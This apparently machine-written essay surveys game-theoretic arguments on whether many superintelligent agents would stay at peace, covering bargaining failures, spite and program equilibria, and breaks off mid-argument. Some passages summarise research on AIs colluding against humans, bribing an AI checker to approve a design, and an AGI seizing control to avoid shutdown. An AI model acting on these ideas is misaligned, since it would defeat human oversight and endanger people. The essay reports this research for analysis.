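# Would a society of superintelligent agents be stable?

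## What does it mean for a society of superintelligent agents to be stable?

A superintelligent agent is a system that pursues goals and far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. No one has built one yet, but researchers in AI safety, philosophy and economics ask what would happen if many existed, with none in charge of the rest. They ask whether the agents would keep the peace, whether one would come to dominate, and whether they would keep the same goals and follow the same rules over time. Most of the work is theoretical and draws on game theory (the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide), evolutionary biology and sociology. Lately it has also drawn on experiments with current AI agents built on large language models.

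### One power at the top, or many

Much of the older writing about superintelligence assumed that a single system would overtake all the others and take control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual term for such a world, "singleton", which he defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. It could even be a moral code that spreads until everyone follows it, because its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders.

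In a multipolar world, by contrast, several independent agents hold comparable power. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe it as a future that several superintelligences shape through friendly or hostile interactions. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes an oligopoly of a few rival AIs from a "fully diluted" world with an almost unlimited number. The number matters because game theory can model a handful of rivals individually, while a vast population calls for the methods that economists and evolutionary biologists use on large groups.

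A multipolar world could become a singleton without its agents giving up their goals. Bostrom allows a singleton to contain an enormous variety of independent agents with goals of their own, much as a liberal democracy does. If a hundred superintelligent agents signed a treaty that none of them could break, and it settled all the important questions, they would have formed a singleton. So an argument that such agents would reach a complete and lasting agreement is also, by Bostrom's definition, an argument that the multipolar world would end peacefully.

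A multipolar world is not necessarily a society. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu et al., 2026) counts a population of AI agents as a society only if it has four properties.

Each member of the society must have its own objectives, which it can pursue even against the other members or the system as a whole. This rules out a software team of a planning agent, a coding agent and a reviewing agent, since all three exist only to serve the common task. Members' objectives may be identical, as when every trader in a market wants to maximise its own profit.

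A society needs rules and governance: shared limits on what agents may do, ways to settle disputes, and consequences for violations. Agents that act on the open internet for separate users and deal with one another through improvised channels are not a society, even if they interact often.

Autonomy means that the agents themselves make most of the decisions. Lee and colleagues therefore exclude the trading algorithms on financial exchanges. Those programs have rival objectives and strict rules and operate at scale, but they execute strategies that people wrote in advance, so the members of the society are the trading firms.

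Finally, scale and complexity require a large population whose members keep interacting and influencing one another. Two or three agents negotiating a price are too few. A commercial chatbot that serves billions of people doesn't qualify either, because its many copies form no lasting relations with each other.

Lee and colleagues say that no existing population has all four. Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote, has the scale, but outsiders cannot tell from the public record how much of the activity the agents chose themselves and how much their users prompted.

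The definition fits current AI agents better than superintelligent ones. Lee and colleagues have in mind rules that a hosting platform imposes, and a host strong enough to impose rules on superintelligent agents would be close to a singleton. The definition also makes it hard to call a society unstable when its rules collapse, because without rules it no longer counts as a society. And much of the theory of conflict concerns two or three parties, which Lee and colleagues would consider too few. It seems better to treat the four properties as describing a fully developed society, and to also consider groups that are small or have no rules, since a society could begin as such a group or decay into one.

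### Four things that may or may not last

A society of superintelligent agents could be stable in at least four senses. Peace is stable if the agents avoid conflicts whose outcome every party likes less than some other outcome they could have had. The division of power is stable if each agent's share of resources and strength stays roughly the same. Goals are stable if the agents, and the population as a whole, keep pursuing what they pursue now. Rules are stable if the agents keep to the same laws and treaties, including the procedures for amending them.

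Any of these can hold while another fails. An agent that invests better than its neighbours might go from a tenth of the world's computing power to nine tenths purely through trade, which would change the division of power without breaking the peace. The reverse happens in a long war between equals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry about "long-term ineffectual warfare", in which the fighting goes on and no one wins.

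Agents' goals can change while the rules they live under stay the same. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes AIs that start out well disposed towards humans, keep learning from one another, and gradually move away from their original values. They could do all of this without breaking a contract. Rules can also fail when no agent's goals have changed. If the agents shared out the energy from a fleet of solar collectors by a set formula, and one of them then made fusion power cheap, they might abandon the formula within a week even though each still wanted the same things.

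The distinction matters because arguments for stability usually concern only one of the four. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" because surveillance, mind control and other security technology could prevent any internal challenger from emerging. This is a reason to expect the singleton to stay in power, but a much weaker reason to expect it to keep the same goals for ever.

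### Equilibrium, in numbers

Game theorists would start from a narrower idea, equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no agent can gain by changing only its own. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one version, two agents, A and B, each choose whether to hold back from building weapons or to arm. Each cell gives A's payoff first and then B's.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
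| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A arms | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by arming. If B arms, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by arming. Arming is better for A in both cases, and for B too because the game is symmetrical. So the only equilibrium is a conflict in which both arm and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

This reasoning doesn't depend on the players being slow or confused, and cleverer players would only see the answer sooner. To avoid this outcome, they need a different game. Clifton uses the example to make that point in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* Both prisoners would like to sign a binding contract to cooperate, but they have no way to do so. Suppose they did, and the contract took 3 points from anyone who armed. Arming would then score 2 against an opponent who holds back and minus 2 against one who arms.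 Holding back would be better in both cases, so no one would incur the penalty.

Repetition can partly replace a contract, and it also shows why stability requires more than an equilibrium. Let A and B play the original game round after round, and let each value a payoff in the next round at nine tenths of the same payoff now. Suppose they follow a harsh rule under which both hold back until someone arms, and then both arm forever. Unbroken restraint is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + ..., or 30 in total. An agent that arms today gets 5 at once and then 1 per round forever, which is worth 14 in total. Neither wants to arm, so the rule is an equilibrium. But even a small shock, such as one weapon built by mistake or one false report of a weapon that both sides believe, would end the peace permanently.

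A milder rule repairs this. After a breach both agents arm for two rounds and then go back to holding back. A deliberate breach is now worth about 28.6, still less than 30, so restraint remains an equilibrium, and after an accident the pair returns to it. (One round of retaliation would be too little. A breach would then be worth 30.2.)

A large shock changes the game itself. If a new weapon raises the reward for arming against a peaceful opponent from 5 to 7, a breach under the mild rule is worth about 30.6, and the peace fails. Under the harsh rule a breach is worth only 16, and the peace survives unless the reward rises above 21. In this example the harsh rule withstands the invention but, unlike the mild rule, cannot recover from an accident. A weapon that eliminated the victim would defeat both rules, because no one would be left to retaliate.

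A society that settles down after a large shock may settle into a different state from the one it was in before. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) points out that most coordination problems have several self-reinforcing solutions, some far better than others, and that small differences can decide which one a group ends up in. Leaving a bad one may be difficult or impossible. In the repeated game above, for example, permanent arming is also an equilibrium. The paper uses the word "cooperation" for the continuing process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids harmful ones. It treats any particular equilibrium as something that shifts over time, so on this account a society could function well without ever reaching a fixed state.

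### For how long, and for whom

A claim of stability means little without a length of time. If we treat the years as independent for simplicity, a society with a 1 percent chance of breaking down each year has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and about 1 chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.07 percent. A society that looks stable over a human career may therefore be almost certain to fail over the periods that interest people who write about the long-term future.

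Calendar time is also a poor guide to stability because the agents act so fast. Trivedi and colleagues note that policy changes which might take an organisation months can take days with AI. The number of decisions, upgrades and chances for error probably matters more than the number of years, and superintelligent agents could fit a great many into one year.

A stable society is not necessarily a good one. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the stable outcome is for both sides to arm, even though both would be better off if neither did. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, but that a bad singleton would be worse than a bad state. A badly run state may lose ground to its competitors, its people may leave, and better-run neighbours offer a model for reform. A singleton has no competitors or neighbours to correct it in these ways. Some instability in a multipolar world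 comes from this kind of correction.

What is good for the agents may also be bad for humans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single agent wins, there is a one in ten chance that it shares those values, whereas in a large population about a tenth of the agents would be on humanity's side, and humans might hold some influence as junior partners in a coalition. They tentatively prefer the multipolar world, with many agents, but add that its advantage depends on how rare persistent conflict would be, since humanity could end up as a "civilian casualty" of a war among the agents.

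### Would intelligence be enough?

Most of the debate is between two positions. The first is that very capable agents would avoid nearly all costly conflict by agreement. Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance and cooperation, named this the "super-cooperative AGI (artificial general intelligence) hypothesis", which holds that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely capable at cooperating with one another. When conflict is costly, there is by definition another outcome that every party would prefer. Agents clever enough to see that outcome have a reason to look for a way to reach it, even if they aren't kind, and they may have ways that humans lack.

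One such way is to merge. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them, and *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AIs could combine theirs and become a single agent. An agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants staples could hand their resources to a successor that values both in agreed proportions, leaving no separate agents to fight each other. The post also argues that agents that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. This undermines the economist Robin Hanson's hope that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace with the same laws that protected human property.

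Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, about agents that coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. Yudkowsky expects 20 superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. This coordination would also defeat a plan to have one AI check another's work. The AI that designs something could promise half the universe to any checker that approves the design, and a checker able to verify the promise would accept.

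These proposals depend on how the agents are built. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* argues that AIs look increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions, and that merging them would then be not much more realistic than merging the utility functions of two humans. It also argues that, at least until researchers can interpret such systems much better, reading another AI's code is like humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. This objection is strong for AIs that resemble current ones, but weaker for superintelligent agents, because they might design successors that are easier to read.

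The opposing position is that instability comes from incentives and the structure of the situation, which intelligence does not remove. Trivedi and colleagues argue that cooperation is a property of the equilibrium among several agents, so no one can produce it by making a single agent more capable. They illustrate this with an imagined Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Competing AI reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings for their users, the restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms adjust to the false demand. Although every system does what its objective requires, tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people cannot get dinner.

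They think greater capability may make such failures worse. The harder an agent exploits a pattern in others' behaviour, the more reason the others have to change it, which erodes the agent's advantage. These changes are more abrupt when the agent is more capable. But their argument is aimed at AI that developers train as if the world, including other agents, were fixed. In the extreme case they consider, the system can predict everything except how others will respond to its arrival. Much of this criticism would not apply to a superintelligent agent that modelled those responses well, which is the kind of agent the agreement position assumes.

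The two sides disagree about whether capability lets agents change the game or only play it better. If superintelligent agents can write the contract that the prisoners lacked, mutual defection in the one-shot dilemma tells us little about them. But the ability to make contracts doesn't determine which contract they would make. Clifton observes that rational agents can fail to coordinate on a peaceful equilibrium even where one exists. So even if 20 superintelligences have a natural equilibrium, as Yudkowsky says, it doesn't follow that they would reach it.

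Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give the fullest list of what can go wrong among advanced AI agents. They describe three types of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal choose incompatible means, as when some drivers keep left and others keep right. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate in ways that others have reason not to want, such as price fixing. Seven risk factors can lead to these failures: private information; network effects, in which a small change in a few agents or their connections transforms the whole group's behaviour; selection pressures that favour undesirable traits; destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops among agents that adapt to each other; difficulty making credible commitments and building trust;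 emergent agency, in which harmless parts combine into a whole with new goals or abilities; and security weaknesses specific to groups of agents. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems become better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, because the agents' own objectives work against the desired outcome, and more capable agents may produce worse results.

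## Why might agents that know the cost of conflict still fight?

Wars between states raise the same puzzle as conflict between superintelligent agents. Both sides know that fighting will destroy things they value, so both should prefer a deal that gives each what it expects from the war without the destruction. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked what could stop two rational governments from reaching and keeping such a deal. Much of the later work on conflict between AI systems builds on Fearon's answer.

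### The bargaining model

Two parties, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as territory, with a total value of 100. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting also has a cost for each side, whoever wins. A expects 100p minus its own cost, and B expects 100(1 − p) minus its cost. Each side prefers any settlement that gives it more than it expects from fighting.

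Suppose A and B could go to war over a prize worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting whoever wins. A expects 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and B expects 40 − 10 = 30, so both would do better with any split that gives A between 50 and 70. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It is 20 wide because the war would destroy 20 in total.

Changing the odds shifts the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, but doesn't eliminate it. If A's chance of winning were 90%, the range would run from 80 to 100. So an imbalance of power does not explain a war, and neither does one side's expectation of gaining by fighting. If A held only 30 of the 100 today, it would rather fight than accept the current split, but B would rather hand over another 20 or 30 than fight. Fearon makes a similar objection to explanations that appeal to anarchy, the lack of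 any authority above states. Anarchy leaves states free to fight, but it doesn't explain why they would choose a war over a deal that both would prefer.

In the model, the cost of war is relative to the value of the prize. An agent that cares enormously about winning therefore has a low cost, even if it would lose a lot of hardware. If each side's cost were 1, the range of deals both would accept would shrink to between 59 and 61, which leaves little room for error.

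Fearon's argument depends on three assumptions: there is a true probability of victory and both sides know there is one, neither side likes to gamble over the stakes, and the parties can divide the prize as finely as they wish. Fearon thinks few leaders like to gamble over the stakes, with Hitler as a possible exception. Artificial agents might do so more often. For example, if an agent's only project needs 80 of the 100 units at stake, it has no use for a settlement of 60 and would prefer a 60% chance of getting all 100.

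### Secrets about strength and resolve

To avoid war, the parties also have to know which deals both would prefer to it. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and A knows the odds of winning a war but not how much it would hurt B. There is a 25% chance that B is tough and would lose only 10, and a 75% chance that B is fragile and would lose 30. A tough B accepts any deal that leaves it with at least 30, while a fragile B accepts as little as 10. A can demand 70, which either kind of B would grant, or 90, which a fragile B would grant but a tough B would answer with war. If A expects to get 50 from a war, demanding 90 is worth 80 on average (three quarters of 90 plus a quarter of 50), compared with 70 for the safer demand. A therefore demands 90 and accepts a 25% risk of a war it would rather avoid.

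A has made no mistake here, and asking B wouldn't help, because a fragile B would also claim to be tough if that made A soften its demand. A tough party can prove that it is tough only by doing something a fragile one would avoid, such as mobilising its army, and such signals often work because they risk war. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. German leaders expected Russia to bluster whether or not it meant to fight, so the warning had little effect on them.

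The two sides can also disagree about who would win. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If A puts its chance of winning at 60% and B puts its own at 70%, A wants at least 50 and B wants at least 60, so no split satisfies both. Fearon argues that rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so this disagreement requires secrets. Sharing the secrets would make a deal possible, but it might also make them useless. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated an even chance if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing the plans on which its chances depended.

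Fearon is unsure how often private information of this kind matters. If it mattered a lot, governments should become less confident of winning when an opponent refuses to back down, but Fearon knows of no clear case of this. Limited reasoning about a complicated world may be a more important reason that governments disagree about who would win. That is encouraging for superintelligent agents, who would presumably reason better, but their world might also be harder to reason about because it would contain other superintelligent agents.

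In a population of many agents, reputation can also be a reason to fight. Fearon notes that a state may fight a destructive war over something minor because a concession would show other states that it is an easy target. In a two-party dispute, A would accept 55 rather than fight for an expected 50. With 98 other agents watching, A also has to consider what they would demand after seeing it settle for 55.

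Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that private information is a poor explanation for long wars, because fighting teaches each side what the other can do. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years, and by then the fighters probably had little left to learn about each other. If superintelligent agents learn faster than human fighters, any wars between them caused by private information should be short. A long and indecisive war among them would probably have another cause.

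### Promises that will not hold

The second obstacle remains even when the parties know everything about each other. Suppose A and B must divide a prize worth 100 today and another worth 100 tomorrow. A has a 60% chance of winning a war today, but only a 10% chance tomorrow because B is growing. The winner of a war today gets both prizes, and each side loses 10 if they fight on either day. Each day, B proposes a division, and A accepts it or fights.

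Tomorrow A would expect 10 − 10 = 0 from fighting, so B can offer nothing and A will accept. The most B can give A today is the whole of today's prize, 100. Fighting today is worth 60% of 200, less 10, or 110, so A attacks.

The war gives A 110 and B 70. If B could commit to giving A 60 on each day, A would get 120 and B 80, so both would be better off. But both know today that B will have no reason tomorrow to pay a rival that can no longer threaten it.

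Political scientists call this a preventive war. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear an attack. It also doesn't need to think its rival is unusually greedy, since almost anyone in B's position would stop paying. German leaders in 1914 worried in this way about Russia's growing military power. Fearon doubts that this worry started the war by itself, but thinks it made them much more willing to risk one.

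The outcome in this example depends on B making the offers. If A made tomorrow's proposal, it could keep 20, because B would get only 80 by fighting. Today's prize plus that 20 would be enough to keep A from attacking. Powell shows that war occurs no matter who makes the offers if the amount the rising side can secure by fighting grows, from one period to the next, by more than peace would save. Here B's amount grows by 10, from 70 to 80, while peace saves 20. If war cost each side less than 5, peace would save less than 10, and A would attack whoever made the offers.

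Powell finds the same mechanism behind two other problems Fearon describes. One arises when whoever strikes first gains a large advantage, and the other when the parties bargain over something that is itself a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more. Computing power could raise the same problem among AI agents, because an agent that received it would bargain from a stronger position afterwards. Fearon adds that such a dispute leads to war only if the smallest possible transfer sharply changes the odds of winning. Agents could probably trade computing power in small enough pieces to avoid this, but a new method that doubled what every chip could do would be harder to hand over gradually.

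### Prizes that cannot be split

Now suppose the prize of 100 is a single object that only one side can own. The side that doesn't get it has 0, which is less than it could expect from war (50 for A, 30 for B), so that side would do better to fight.

Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains many wars. The loser could take payment in some other form, or the parties could take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to share out construction contracts. Powell objects more strongly that war is already a lottery, so the parties could always draw lots with the same odds, without the destruction. If A and B held a draw that gave A a 60% chance, it would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B. The agent that needs 80 units could also gamble this way instead of going to war.

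The parties have no way to make the loser respect the result. Once B has lost the draw, it can get an expected 30 by fighting and 0 by honouring the agreement. Powell therefore treats indivisible prizes as another case of promises that don't hold. Such prizes would pose little danger in a society of agents that could bind themselves to agreements, but would be one more possible source of conflict if the agents couldn't.

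### Fighting with nothing left to hide

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) extend Fearon's list to advanced AI in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of posts from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. They first ask whether there is any outcome that all the agents would prefer to conflict. If there is none, the agents fight because fighting suits at least one of them. If there is one, something stops them from reaching it, and the possible obstacles fall into two branches.

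Agents may fight even in equilibrium, when each correctly predicts the others' strategies and responds as well as it can. This can happen when they have reason to keep secrets, cannot make binding promises, or cannot allocate an indivisible prize by lottery. They may also fight out of equilibrium, because at least one has misjudged what another would do.

Clifton and colleagues argue informally that the list is complete. If agents know everything relevant about one another, can make promises that depend on other agents' promises, and can use a lottery that everyone will respect, then each can promise to do its part in a peaceful settlement on condition that the others do theirs. Any settlement that gives each agent more than it could secure alone can become an equilibrium in this way. So if every equilibrium involves conflict, the agents must lack the information, the ability to make such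 promises, or the lottery. If a peaceful equilibrium exists and they fight anyway, they have failed to coordinate on it. The argument covers agents that maximise expected utility, apart from some edge cases that Clifton and colleagues consider implausible. Agents that reason badly can end up at war for other reasons.

Fearon's list leaves out failure to coordinate, which can cause a fight even between completely honest agents. Suppose A and B both know that the range runs from 50 to 70, and each commits to a demand at the same time. They split any remainder equally if their demands total less than 100, and fight if the total is more than 100.

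| | B demands 35 | B demands 45 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 55 | 60, 40 | 55, 45 |
| A demands 65 | 65, 35 | 50, 30 |

A does best by demanding 65 if B is going to demand 35, and by demanding 55 if B is going to demand 45. Both outcomes are peaceful equilibria, but A prefers the first and B prefers the second. If each thinks the other will probably give way, A demands 65, B demands 45, and they go to war, even though neither has lied or misjudged the other's strength or the cost of fighting. An agent that visibly committed to its higher demand before the other moved would get the better deal, so both have a reason to commit quickly.

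Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems communicate better, but they use the word for agents that share a goal. A and B have partly opposed goals, so better communication would help them much less. Fearon is similarly optimistic about a game in which both sides prefer the same equilibrium, where talking should be enough. Powell raises a more serious doubt. If a war leaves everyone worse off than an available peaceful equilibrium would, saying that the parties chose the wrong equilibrium only weakly explains it, unless we can also say why they would choose it. That objection seems fair for a dispute that recurs every week, since the agents could learn. It carries less weight if one bad guess is enough to start a war that destroys one of them.

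People often solve coordination problems with focal points, which are solutions that stand out to everyone. For example, when people try to pick the same positive number without talking, most choose 1. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that a war between humans and AIs could escalate because the two sides would lack focal points. Human armies can agree to spare cities and civilians partly because both sides have them, but AIs may have neither.

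This problem should be milder among AIs, especially if they descend from similar models and all depend on data centres and power stations. In the example above, an equal division of the savings from peace gives A 60. Two agents that think alike might both settle on that division, but agents with different ideas of fairness might not. Goldstein also suggests building AIs with very different architectures to make it hard for them to combine against humans, but this variety could also make it harder for them to keep the peace with one another.

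### Agents that want others to lose

So far each agent has cared only about its own share. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as a preference for frustrating others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. A spiteful agent has a conflict-seeking preference because it counts some of the damage from conflict as a benefit.

Spite narrows the range of splits that both sides prefer to war. In the earlier example of a single prize of 100, that range ran from 50 to 70. If each side values a unit of the other's loss at half a unit of its own gain, the range shrinks to between about 57 and 63. If each values the other's loss as highly as its own gain, the range closes, because each regards the other's losses in the war as full compensation for its own. If spite is any stronger, no split is better than war for both.

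One spiteful agent is not enough to close the range. If A has this much spite and B has none, A will accept no less than 60, but B would still concede up to 70 to avoid a fight. So A's spite gets it a better deal if B knows about it. If B doesn't, it may offer 55, and A will fight. Macé and colleagues consider whether making an AI less spiteful would make it easier to exploit. They don't think this outweighs the benefit, partly because other agents would have to notice the change to exploit it.

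Spite could come from training. Hammond and colleagues suggest that evolution plausibly favoured vengefulness, aggression and spite towards outsiders in humans, and that developers could select for the same traits if they judged AI systems on their performance relative to others. When two agents compete on the difference between their scores, each gains as much from lowering its rival's score by a point as from raising its own by a point, which is the level of spite at which the bargaining range closed.

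In evolutionary models, whether spite can spread depends on the form of selection. In the usual model, the replicator dynamic, a strategy spreads if its payoff is above the population's average, and spite cannot establish itself. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) discusses a variant by Morgan and Steglitz in which a strategy spreads if its payoff is higher than that of the opponents it meets. An agent that gives up 1 unit of payoff to make its opponent lose 3 is worse off by 1 in the usual model, but in the variant it gains 2 relative to its opponent, so spite can spread.

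Harming a rival is less likely to improve an agent's relative position in a larger group. Suppose an agent gives up 1 point to make a rival lose 3. In a group of three, the average of the other two falls by 1.5, so the agent gains 0.5 relative to that average. In a group of a hundred, the agent loses about 0.97 relative to the average of the others. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a model of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it and leave both with nothing. Under strong selection, spite became rarer as the population grew. A handful of rival superintelligent agents may therefore be more prone to spite than a vast population.

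Developers could avoid some of this pressure fairly easily. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* proposes dividing the entrants in a contest into two groups. Each entrant plays only against the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own, so it gains nothing from an opponent's low score. The drawback is that the organisers learn somewhat less about how the entrants compare. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* recommends that developers avoid selecting agents on relative performance and filter out human feedback that could reward spite. All this evidence comes from models and from analogies with human evolution. How spiteful a superintelligent agent would be after ordinary training is an open question.

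### What greater capability would change

Better reasoning should reduce wars that come from miscalculation. It would do little to prevent wars driven by spite, because an agent that wants its rival to suffer would become better at causing that suffering. It could increase or decrease private information, since agents would get better at both uncovering secrets and keeping them.

Goldstein thinks that humans and AIs of roughly comparable power would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war between them, and gives many reasons. An AI's scores on multiple-choice tests can't be converted into its chances of victory. There has never been such a war, and the weapons might be new. Humans understand little of how AI systems reach their decisions, and the systems can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations. AIs also act on a different time scale, and because they run on silicon,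 a biological weapon might not harm them. Humans may also be overconfident, because many doubt that an AI could ever be more than a docile tool.

Only some of these reasons apply to a conflict among AIs. The lack of past wars, the novelty of the weapons and unexpected behaviour would still matter. But superintelligent agents would share a time scale and a physical basis, and would have no obvious reason to underestimate machines. They might also be much better than humans at testing one another's abilities. On balance, they should agree about their chances of winning more often than humans and AIs would, though perhaps less often than two human armies that have fought over the same border for a century.

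Sudden shifts in power look the most dangerous, since gradual ones leave time to adjust the terms of a deal. Goldstein gives three reasons why AIs may gain power relative to humans: performance improves predictably with more data and computation, new abilities can appear abruptly as models grow, and AIs may improve themselves, with each improvement speeding up the next. Goldstein also notes that self-improvement could become a subject of dispute. Any compromise that allowed a limited amount of it would also allow a limited shift in power.

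Between humans and AIs, both sides can see which one is rising, but among superintelligent agents it may be unclear who will make the next breakthrough. This uncertainty doesn't by itself give any agent a reason for preventive war. In the two-day example, suppose that A's chance of winning tomorrow is as likely to be 90% as 10%. A can then expect an average of 40 tomorrow, because B would have to offer it 80 in the good case and nothing in the bad one. An offer of a little over 70 today is enough to keep A from attacking, and B gains by making it. The danger comes when one agent can see that it is about to fall behind, for example because a rival has just begun a training run that it can't match.

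Greater capability could also make war less destructive, for example if an agent could seize a rival's data centres intact. The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war is only as wide as the destruction they avoid by not fighting. A less destructive war would narrow that range, so smaller errors could prevent a settlement.

### One aggressor among many

None of these causes makes war certain. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in war is partly a matter of chance. Small chances add up in a large population. Twenty agents form 190 pairs. If each pair independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to war in a given year, the chance of at least one war that year would be about 17%.

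*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, January 2026) models one AGI and one human authority that may shut it down. The AGI compares the value of seizing control at once with the value of never doing so. If it values reward at each step 99% as much as reward one step earlier, and faces a 1% risk of shutdown at every step, it gains by attacking unless it would lose more than about 49 steps' worth of reward by doing so. Saklakov argues that if the AGI would lose nothing by attacking, there is no stable peace, because the humans foresee the attack and try to strike first.

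Saklakov then conjectures that the same holds for many agents: if even one of several AGIs would lose nothing by seizing power, the only equilibrium involves some conflict, which could draw in the rest. Saklakov offers no proof and leaves this case to future work.

There are reasons to doubt the conjecture as it stands. The model assumes that an attack always succeeds, which is strange for agents of comparable power, and it leaves out bargaining. In Fearon's model, the agent that held 30 of the 100 had a reason to attack, but its rival could remove that reason by conceding enough. The conjecture would hold only if the aggressor were an agent that the others could neither satisfy nor deter, or one whose promises they couldn't trust. Even then, the other nineteen agents might defeat it quickly, which would count as "some conflict" but would be much smaller than a war that engulfs the whole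 society.

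## Could superintelligent agents make promises that hold?

In a multipolar world, no court or police force has authority over the agents, so something else has to make their promises worth keeping. One candidate is the expectation that they will deal with each other again, which game theorists have studied for decades. Others are available mainly to software agents, which might read one another's code or merge into a single agent.

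### Promises kept by repetition

In the arms game described earlier, each agent gets 3 points a round if both show restraint and 1 if both arm. If only one arms, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Under the harsh rule, which punishes any breach with permanent arming, the peace held when a point next round was worth nine tenths of a point now. For any such fraction d, keeping the peace is worth 3/(1 − d) and breaking it is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Keeping it is at least as good whenever d is one half or more, so two agents that patient can keep the promise without outside help.

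The folk theorem extends this result to repeated games in general. If the agents can see one another's moves and are patient enough, some equilibrium produces any average payoffs they could reach through some pattern of play, as long as each agent gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In the arms game that lowest payoff is 1, since an agent that always arms never gets less.

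Superintelligent agents would probably be patient enough in their everyday dealings. If they trade every second, the next round is worth almost as much as this one. But its value also depends on how likely it is to happen. If an agent's d is 0.9 and it sees a 50 percent chance that the game will end after each round, it should act as if d were 0.45, and it will break the peace. A betrayal that destroys the victim ends the game, so repetition protects small promises much better than large ones.

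The theorem also allows bad equilibria. Suppose A and B alternate between a round in which both hold back and a round in which only A arms. A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. If both expect any departure from the pattern to bring permanent arming, B does best to go along with it as long as d is at least about 0.84. With d at 0.9, going along is worth about 15.8 to B at the start of a peaceful round, while betraying A is worth 14. Patience alone doesn't give agents the expectations they need to cooperate in a repeated game. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes this need and gives the example of tit-for-tat, a norm in which each side copies the other's last move.

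### Programs that read each other

A different kind of promise can work even if the agents meet only once. Suppose each agent submits a program to choose its move, and each program can read the other's code before acting. In a program equilibrium, neither agent could do better by submitting a different program.

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004 with a simple program that two earlier writers had also described. The program holds back if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise it arms. Two copies both hold back and get 3 each. If one agent submits a different program, the remaining copy arms, and the agent that switched gets at most 1. So programs have a peaceful equilibrium in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, even though ordinary players don't.

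The weakness is that the code has to match character for character. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy would make the other defect against it, even though the comment doesn't affect the program's behaviour. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to an "all-out war between incompatible cliques". It studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its logic proves only true statements.

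It is hard to guess what two FairBots would do. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about the first, and so on. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. Around 95 percent predicted that the search for a proof would end without finding one and both programs would defect.

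Both programs cooperate. The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem: if a system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can prove X itself. Here X is the statement that both FairBots hold back, and the argument goes like this:

1. If X has a proof, both programs will find it and hold back. This follows from their code, so the system can prove "if X has a proof, then X".
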